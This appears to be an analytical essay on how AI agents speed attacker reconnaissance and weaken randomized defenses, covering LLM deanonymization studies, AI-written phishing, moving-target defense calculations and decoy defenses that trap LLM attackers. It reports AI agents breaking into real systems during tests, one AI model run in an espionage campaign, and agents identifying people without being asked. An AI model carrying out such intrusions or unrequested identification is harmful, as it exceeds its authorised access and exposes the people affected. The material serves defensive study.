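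A year later, such attacks seem to be spreading. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says the attacks cost little largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. In the Chinese campaign, too, Claude worked mostly with standard open-source tools. So far, AI seems to have made reconnaissance faster and cheaper without revealing much that a skilled person couldn't have found.

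AI agents have also gotten into real systems that nobody was trying to attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases show that the agents' skills work outside simulations, but not how well they would work against a careful defender.

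### Learning from past behavior

Someone who drives past an airport's entrances sees the checkpoints once per visit, while an intruder that can read activity logs, calendars or old settings may get months of past placements in an hour. In the 2025 campaign, Claude tried stolen logins on internal systems, including logging infrastructure, but Anthropic doesn't mention any attempt to predict what the defenders would do next.

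The closest measurements concern people's online habits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, with a one-year gap between them. They then asked language models to match each earlier profile with the right one among 10,000 later profiles. When they kept only the most confident matches, so that 99% were right, the attack still matched a third of the users. An older method, which compared the forums people posted in, failed almost completely.

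A few details of people's behavior can be enough to identify them. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave AI agents a few film ratings per person from an anonymized Netflix dataset. The agents identified 79.2% of the people, while a classical matching method identified 56.0%.

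None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict a guard's next position, which is a different task from recognizing people by their habits. The model that traced the elliptic-curve seeds came closer to prediction, but those numbers came from a predictable program rather than a sound random draw.

### Identifying the people behind anonymous accounts

Employees who post anonymously may mention projects, software or complaints that their employer would rather keep private. These posts are more useful to an attacker who can connect them to a particular person and workplace.

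Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts and access to web search. It correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. When unsure, it usually gave no answer. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. At those rates, an attacker could investigate a thousand similar accounts for at most $4,000 and get about 670 right names and 74 wrong ones.

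They estimate that a dedicated human investigator could need hours for what the agent did in minutes. The comparison is rough because they didn't test people on the same profiles. They think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is that the work now costs less. The test profiles were easier to identify than most anonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying very hard to hide.

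An attacker interested in a particular institution is more likely to start with a list of its staff and look for their anonymous accounts. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The table gives the share of people whose accounts each method found. An attacker who wants more reliable matches has to discard more matches.

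| Method | Found when 90% of matches are right | Found when 99% of matches are right |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching of jobs, cities and skills | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for profiles with similar meaning | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, with language models checking the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Everyone in this experiment had an account to find, whereas most of an institution's staff probably don't. Let π be the share who do, *T* the chance that the attack finds the right account for one of them, and *M* the chance that it picks a wrong one. Let *F* be the chance that it picks an account for someone who has none. The share of its matches that are right is then

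π*T*/(π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose one employee in a hundred has an account, *T* is 50% and *M* is zero. For 90% of the matches to be right, the attack can pick an account for at most about one in 1,800 employees who don't have one. An attack can meet this standard by answering only in the clearest cases. On the Reddit data, Lermen and colleagues correctly matched at least 9% of the people who had a matching account, with 90% of all matches right, even when only one person in 10,000 had such an account. That may be enough for an attacker who needs only one careless employee.

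People who share more are much easier to identify across sites. Lermen and colleagues tried to match users across film forums and succeeded for 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Interviews with the names removed

Institutions also publish text about people after removing their names. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people and asked AI models to identify the people. They tested 15 setups, and those with web search could make up to ten searches per interview. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of those five used models that anyone can download.

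Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training. Once a search result mentioned the right person, the agents identified them more than 88% of the time, so the hard part was finding the right page. The models' confidence was also a good guide to whether their answers were right. In six setups with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models were most confident about. An attacker can therefore discard most of the errors without checking them.

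When Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real, anonymized interviews that Anthropic had published, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, a much lower rate than for the artificial interviews. One reason is that the artificial interviews were based on facts from people's websites, so there was always something to find. The true rate for the real interviews could be higher than 3.4%, because nobody outside Anthropic has the participants' names to check against. Still, an ordinary employee is probably harder to identify than someone with a public website.

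Specialists are easier to identify. From the same Anthropic collection, Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and their agent identified nine, with two probable errors. It could compare the interviews with published papers. People are harder to identify from some documents. Lermen and colleagues mention a study in which even the best models struggled with anonymized court decisions.

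Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes worked out who a person was during harmless tasks, without being asked to. A company that gives an assistant both web search and anonymized staff surveys could therefore expose its employees by accident.

### Profiles for targeted messages

Once an attacker knows who works at an institution, it can collect facts about those people and write messages they are likely to trust. Lermen and colleagues summarize two studies. In one, a system of four AI agents drew personal details from anonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. In the other, AI agents collected public information about people and produced comprehensive profiles of 88% of them. The agents then used the profiles to write deceptive emails, and people clicked on the links about as often as they clicked on links in emails written by human experts.

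An AI agent that writes phishing emails as well as an expert can write to everyone, whereas the expert has time for only a few important targets. Fooling an employee can also give an attacker facts about the institution that aren't public. But a click in an experiment corresponds to only the first step of an attack, and an employee who reports the email warns the defender.

### Where the agents had nothing to read

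In all these tests, the information was on a network or the web. A paper guard roster, a conversation in a corridor or a lock that isn't networked leaves no trace there unless somebody writes about it or posts a photograph. An agent might guess at offline arrangements from job advertisements and staff posts, but none of these tests measured how accurate such guesses would be.

An agent also can't discover a decision that nobody has made yet. It can steal a schedule that a manager wrote a month ahead, but if the defender uses a sound random source to draw each day's placement that morning, an agent that breaks in the night before can't learn what the placement will be.

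Few of these tests had a defender who was watching for surveillance. Nobody was on guard in Zero Energy, and the Hacker News users weren't trying to mislead anyone. The experiments with AI agents and decoys are an exception, and their results depended heavily on what information the agents had about the decoys. Wen and Li also replaced identifying details in their interviews with plausible false ones. This halved the average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the person.

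### Defenders with the same tools

A defender can use AI to find out what an attacker could learn. Anyone who plans to publish interviews or survey answers can first ask an agent to identify the people in them, as Lermen and colleagues suggest for datasets. Hiding names may not be enough to prevent identification. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews that at least one model had already identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them.

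Telling the models to respect privacy lowered their accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but they had already found the name in 37% of the cases where they withheld it. An attacker with its own copy of a model would leave that instruction out. Rewriting the text is more promising. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) presents a method that masks revealing passages and has a language model reconstruct the text around them. This method led to fewer identifications than every other method tested except those that add mathematically calibrated noise, and it kept 72% to 76% of the useful information.

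Software companies have gained more. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said at the launch of its annual report in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Programmers on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. Horne gives AI much of the credit for the fixes, but the counts don't separate flaws that AI found from the rest, and nobody knows how many remain.

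The British government has also used AI to search its own public code for unknown flaws. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which officials and specialists did this with advanced models. Attackers can search the same code, so it matters who finds a flaw first. The two agencies warn that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws.

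Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they then fix it. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported later in November involved familiar weaknesses, many of which organizations could presumably have dealt with already. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, while a faulty automatic repair can shut down a hospital's records or a company's payroll.

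Access to the best models may offset some of this. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. At the median cost on Zero Energy, such a user could run a simulated attack every week for less than $9,000 a year in model usage, though attacks on a larger network would probably cost more. These exercises are most useful for finding flaws that the company can repair. If an agent also maps the company's sensors and decoys, the company has to move or disguise them before a real intruder maps them too.

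## How better surveillance erodes the gains from randomization

AI agents may let an attacker check more targets, observe a defender's placement more often, strike sooner after seeing it, avoid detection and learn more from scattered clues. Researchers can use the models to quantify each of these changes, but they have tested few of the resulting numbers against real attackers.

The attacker's earliest looks remove most of the gain from randomization. In the example with ten equal targets and four guards, the first look removes two thirds of the gain, and none remains after the fourth.

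The defender's loss grows more steadily with the attacker's chance of seeing the whole placement. In the same example, an attacker that sees the placement with probability *u* and otherwise sees nothing succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4*u*, so the loss keeps growing until the attacker sees every placement. In a General Lotto game, scouting stops helping a weaker attacker once the attacker sees more forces than it can match. A network intruder usually doesn't face that limit, because it may need only one open machine.

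### The delay between seeing and striking

Suppose the attacker sees the whole placement, picks an open target and strikes after a delay *L*. Meanwhile, the defender replaces the placement with a fresh draw at random times, *r* times a day on average. With probability *e*⁻ʳᴸ there is no redraw during the delay, and the target is still open. After a redraw, the target has a guard with probability *k*/*n*. The attacker's chance of success is therefore

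1 − (*k*/*n*)(1 − *e*⁻ʳᴸ),

and the defender keeps a share 1 − *e*⁻ʳᴸ of the gain from randomization. The table shows the result for ten targets, four guards and one redraw a day on average.

| Delay before the strike | Share of the gain that the defender keeps | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 99.9% | 60% |
| Two days | 86% | 65% |
| One day | 63% | 75% |
| Eight hours | 28% | 89% |
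| One hour | 4% | 98% |

The share of the gain that a defender keeps depends only on the product of *r* and *L*, so a defender facing an attacker that is 48 times faster has to redraw 48 times as often to keep the same share. With a one-hour delay, the defender has to redraw every 87 minutes on average to keep half the gain, and every 26 minutes to keep 90%. Redrawing that often is feasible for network sensors that software can move, but not for police officers.

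The delay is counted from the attacker's last look at the target, not from the start of its preparations. If an attacker plans for a month but can check the target an hour before striking, and call off the attack if it finds a guard, the delay is one hour. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, the AI agent took one to four hours to get from its first scan to exploring the inside of a network. At that speed, one redraw a day would preserve only 4% to 15% of the gain from randomization. These percentages are calculated, not measured, and the times come from a single campaign.

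Redrawing at a fixed time is riskier than redrawing at random times. If the defender redraws at six every morning, an attacker that looks at five past six can take 20 hours to strike and still face the defenses it saw. With random redraw times, the defender would keep 57% of the gain despite the same 20-hour delay. But the fixed schedule is better against an attacker that needs two days, because it guarantees a redraw before the strike.

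A defender that knows the delay between the attacker's look and its attack can do better still by adapting Lin's method for spacing patrols around a perimeter. Suppose the delay is 12 hours and the defender can redraw once a day on average. It tosses a coin every 12 hours and redraws on heads. Every 12-hour period contains one toss, so the defender keeps half the gain from randomization whenever the attacker looks, compared with 39% if it redraws at fully random times. But if the attacker needs only six hours, it can look and attack between tosses, leaving the defender with none of the gain, while fully random times would still preserve 22%. A defender that is unsure of the attacker's speed should probably choose the random times.

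### Patrols that the attacker can watch

A patrol that the attacker can see protects a target only because it might return before an attack is complete. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas study this in a second paper, *The Uniformed Patroller Game*. A patroller goes from a base to one of *n* locations and returns to the base before the next visit. The attacker waits at one location, sees the patroller only when she is at that location, and needs *m* undisturbed periods to complete an attack.

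With ten locations and a two-period attack, a patroller intercepts 10% of attacks if the attacker can't see her, but only 2.6% if he can see her leave. With many locations, being visible divides her chance of interception by four. The attacker's best time to start is the second period after she leaves, when she is least likely to be at her base, from which she could return at once. Her best response is to stay at the base about half the time when she could be out on a visit, which makes her return harder to predict.

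The relative loss from visibility is much smaller when attacks take longer. With ten locations, visibility lowers the interception rate from 14.5% to 10% for a three-period attack, and from 37.7% to 34.4% for a nine-period attack. For attacks that last an odd number of periods *m*, the relative loss approaches 1/*m* as the number of locations grows. A long attack spans many visits, so a well-timed start helps the attacker less. These results are exact for a patroller who doesn't remember where she has been, and they leave out any deterrent effect of the uniform.

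*Patrol Security Game* lets the attacker choose how long to stay at a target, and compares attackers that see the patrol everywhere, only at their own target, or not at all. An example shows why the penalty for being caught matters. Suppose a patrol visits one of ten sites each period, and the attacker gains 1 for each period it spends at a site, up to and including the period when the patrol arrives.

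If the patrol follows a fixed round and there is no penalty for capture, an attacker that can't see the patrol gains 5.5 on average. One that can see it goes to the site the patrol has just left and gains 10. A penalty doesn't deter this attacker, because it can leave after nine periods, just before the patrol returns. If the patrol picks its next site at random from all ten each period, the attacker faces a 10% chance of capture in every period, whatever it has seen. With a penalty above 10, the attacker expects to lose by attacking, so it stays away.

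*A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker always knows where the patrol is. If the patrol chooses each site independently of its current location, it catches an attacker at a site with probability 1 − (1 − π)^τ, where π is the share of visits that go to that site and τ is the number of periods the attack takes. This formula has the same form as the delay formula, with a new chance in each period that a guard arrives. With ten equally visited sites and five-period attacks, the patrol catches 41% of attackers.

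In this model, hardening a site makes attacks on it take longer, which lets the patrol protect the other sites better too. If five of the ten sites are hardened enough that an attack takes ten periods, the patrol can visit the other five about twice as often, and it then catches 51% of attackers at every site.

The patrol model in *Regstar* (2021) gives the attacker even more information, revealing the patrol's next destination as soon as the patrol sets off. In the example with ten equal sites and five-period attacks, the attacker could reduce the capture rate from 41% to 34% by waiting until the patrol was heading elsewhere. The rate falls no further because the attacker still can't see choices the patrol hasn't made.

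### Moving-target defense

Moving-target defense regularly changes a network's addresses, routes or configurations so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. It is the closest equivalent to redrawing a placement among the defenses researchers have tested on computers.

In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) built a small network with a web server, an application server and a database, and changed the routes between them every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. In the main attack, the intruder must complete two internal steps, each taking three seconds to scan and five seconds to exploit. If the intruder starts a step at a random moment and the routes change every *T* seconds, the chance of finishing that step before the next change is (*T* − 8)/*T*, and the chance of finishing both steps is the square of that.

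The attacks were run on the network, but the reported success rates exactly match this formula, so the rates are best read as calculations rather than experimental measurements. The bottom row of the table gives the formula's result for a much faster attacker.

| Time the attacker needs for each step | Routes change every 10 s | Every 20 s | Every 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 4% | 36% | 54% |
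| 5 seconds | 25% | 56% | 69% |
| 1 second | 81% | 90% | 93% |

The 4% success rate also depends on the attacker starting at a random moment. An attacker that could tell when the routes changed could begin each step just after a change and always finish within ten seconds. Another kind of attack, which used the web server's existing connection to skip one of the steps, succeeded 20% of the time instead of 4%.

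In measurements, changes every ten seconds raised processor use on the controller, the program that directs the network, from 7.6% to 14.9%, and memory use from 21% to 37%. The web server's response time rose from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds. There were no interruptions, and data moved slightly faster on two routes and 19% faster on a third. With changes every 30 seconds, data moved 31% faster on the third route. Since less frequent changes gave a larger improvement, it probably came from the new routing rules rather than the randomization.

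In *Resource versus Responsiveness*, Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla (2026) tested a larger network of 500 simulated computers that all got new addresses every minute. Open connections kept their old addresses until they closed. Two of the three controllers preserved every long connection, and the third lost 3 out of 2,500. Under heavy mixed traffic, the third preserved 96.8% and sometimes delayed a new connection by almost a second. Average processor use ranged from 12% to 28%, depending on the controller.

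The experiment had no attacker, so it shows only that the overhead of frequent changes is acceptable. An intruder with an open connection would presumably keep it too, since the controller can't tell intruders from legitimate users.

According to *LLM* (2026), a paper on predicting which addresses attackers will scan, one earlier scheme could change addresses at most once every 15 minutes because of how networks lease them. Delays are also a problem for some systems. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) cites a study that found long worst-case delays when real-time systems randomized their addresses. Such delays may matter for chargers connected to the power grid.

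Moving a machine also does little to hide it from a thorough search. Suppose one vulnerable machine has one of 65,536 addresses. An attacker that tries them all will find it if it stays put, and will still find it 63% of the time if it moves after every attempt. With three vulnerable machines moving this way, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. This fits *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014), which concludes that shuffling is acceptable when a large address space contains few vulnerable machines, though it burdens legitimate users.

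Randomization therefore helps mainly by making the attacker's old information out of date, but only the information that the defender changes. Changing addresses, for example, does not invalidate a stolen password or fix a software flaw.

### The chance of being noticed

So far, the attacker has been able to look without penalty. Now suppose the defender detects each look with probability *d*, and that detection ends the attack. With ten targets and four guards, a blind strike succeeds 60% of the time. If the attacker checks one target first and goes undetected, the success rate rises to 86.7%, so the overall chance of success is 0.867(1 − *d*). A first look therefore helps the attacker only if *d* is below 4/13, or about 0.31.

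An attacker that has found one guard has a 67% chance of success if it strikes another target without looking first, so a second look helps only if *d* is below 0.27. This limit falls to 0.22 for a third look and 0.14 for a fourth. The table gives the attacker's chance of success if it looks only when that helps.

| Chance that the defender catches each look | Success against four guards | Success against five guards |
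|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 92% | 91% |
| 10% | 85% | 83% |
| 20% | 72% | 68% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |

If the attacker can look at targets without limit or penalty, a fifth guard doesn't help, because the attacker keeps looking until it finds an open target. Catching one look in ten lowers the attacker's chance of success by 15 points. Monitoring also makes the guards more useful, since a fifth guard lowers that chance by ten points once the defender catches 40% of looks. Against an attacker that can look only once, a fifth guard lowers the success rate from 86.7% to 77.8%, and catching one look in ten lowers it by almost the same amount. A defender with money for one more guard may therefore do as well or better by spending it on monitoring.

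According to the same table, if AI agents lowered the attacker's chance of detection from 20% to 5%, the success rate against four guards would rise from 72% to 92%. The loss is capped at 100%, as it is with free looks.

These figures assume that the defender can stop an attacker it catches. If it can only redraw the placement, the attacker falls back to a 60% chance, which is no worse than if it had never looked. Looking then always helps the attacker, though detection still reduces the average benefit. An intruder that loses one internet address may also start again from another, and the defender may ignore an alarm that goes off too often.

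Some experiments suggest that catching an AI attacker early can work well. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* tests a defense that uses decoys to identify an attacker and then redirects it to an isolated copy of the application. An agent using Opus 4.8 broke into the real application in 26 of 40 runs without the defense and in 5 of 40 with it. A second attacker succeeded in 20 of 40 runs without the defense and in none of 31 valid runs with it, though its exploits still worked on the copy. The remaining danger comes from requests that reach the real application before the defense identifies their sender.

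AI can also respond to attacks. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let AI agents block traffic during a simulated attack on a small company network. The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four others, the software rejected the agent's report because it broke the required format, and in one the agent decided not to act. However, these agents were looking for an intruder's remote-control traffic and data theft, which both come after reconnaissance.

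There is little evidence on how often attackers get caught during reconnaissance. *ZERO-APT* (2026) notes that researchers almost always test AI attackers on targets that neither detect them nor respond. Moving the targets doesn't, by itself, seem to make attackers easier to detect. *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) describes a comparison in which attackers worked faster against a static network than a moving one, but were equally able to stay undetected in both.

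Moving defenses and monitoring for reconnaissance may still work well together, because the attacker has to look again after every move. Qian, Fu and Zhu (2020), in *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense*, model an attacker that repeatedly has to find the intrusion detectors and plan a new route around them. If the defender catches one round of reconnaissance in ten and the attacker needs five rounds, the attacker completes all five undetected only 59% of the time.

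### Combining clues and sharing observations

An attacker with enough indirect evidence, such as a shift calendar or a photograph of a parking lot, may not need to see a target. Suppose each clue is right 80% of the time. In the example with four guards, one clue that a target is open raises the probability that it is open from 60% to 86%. A second independent clue raises it to 96%, and a third to 99%. But if all three clues come from the same out-of-date calendar, the probability stays at 86%. An agent that collects a thousand documents may therefore have much less evidence than it appears to have.

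Better inference also can't recover information that the clues don't contain. If the defender draws each placement independently, past placements reveal nothing about today's. The state of one target also reveals little about the others unless the defender uses only a few placements. AI agents have done well at identifying people from scattered details, but it is conjecture that they can work out a current placement in the same way.

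Several attackers can pool what they see. With 90 guards on a hundred targets, a lone attacker who checks one target before attacking succeeds 19% of the time. If ten attackers each check a different target and share the results, an attacker who uses those results succeeds 71% of the time. Pooling also helps attackers learn a pattern faster. In the example of the guard schedule based on a computer's clock, an attacker who checked one target a day needed about a month to work out the starting value. Ten attackers covering all ten targets would need about four days.

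Sharing also weakens the deterrent effect of monitoring. An attacker whose scouting puts its own strike at risk should stop looking once the chance of detection is too high, but a group can send scouts that never strike. If the defender catches each of ten scouts with probability 10%, the whole group of scouts goes undetected 35% of the time. A defender that redraws whenever it catches a scout would lower the success rate from 71% to 31%. But the group could wait and try again, and would need about three attempts on average to complete a round of observations without a scout being caught.

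These numbers are all calculated, and no experiment has measured how much AI attackers gain by pooling observations of a randomized defense. Criminal groups may be reluctant to share observations, because a strike by one group could lead the defender to change the whole defense. Copies of an agent working for one operator wouldn't have that conflict of interest.

### Slow institutions and faster defenders

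Better surveillance probably threatens institutions more than networks, because institutions change slowly and keep records. Suppose a ministry audits four of its ten offices, chosen at random, and redraws them every 90 days on average. A corrupt contractor wants to submit false invoices to an office that isn't under audit. If the contractor needs 90 days to work out the choice from leaked documents and act on it, the ministry keeps 63% of the gain from randomization. If an AI agent cuts this to one day, the ministry keeps 1%, and the contractor's chance of success rises from 75% to over 99%.

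The figures for the ministry are invented, and little is known about how quickly real institutions change their controls or how quickly an agent could infer them. But the calculation shows that an institution can lose nearly all the benefit of randomizing without becoming more careless, because its protection may have come from the time people needed to read its documents.

Defenders also have advantages, since they already know where their guards and sensors are and can rehearse attacks on their own systems. Software can already draw unpredictable placements, and AI could help with the harder job of carrying them out, such as reassigning staff or moving sensors without disrupting normal work. The ministry could also choose which office to audit on the morning of each audit, so that there is no advance list to steal.

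Hardening targets makes the defender less dependent on secrecy. Suppose the defender makes its targets strong enough that half of all attacks on unguarded ones fail. In the original example, a blind attacker then succeeds 30% of the time and one that sees the placement succeeds 50% of the time, so secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate by 20 percentage points instead of 40. Hardening works even if the attacker knows about it, whereas a fifth guard is useless against an attacker that sees everything and strikes immediately.

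The defender can also combine these measures. An attacker that sees all four guards and strikes an hour later succeeds 98% of the time if the defender redraws once a day on average. Redrawing once an hour lowers this to 75%, and also strengthening the targets lowers it to 37%, which is below the 60% success rate of a blind attacker before the defender took these measures.

The targets might not stay that strong. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's latest models broke into a hardened network in every completed run, although nobody was defending it. Improvements that help an attacker find guards can also help it break into what they protect, so a defender should test how strong its targets are against current models.

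The balance will probably differ between networks and institutions. On a network, software can re-randomize defenses in seconds and an alarm can cut off a connection, so a well-run defender may be able to keep up with faster attackers. An organization that relies on people, buildings and quarterly plans has less room to speed up, so it would gain more from keeping current placements off its network and from protections that still work after an attacker has seen them.
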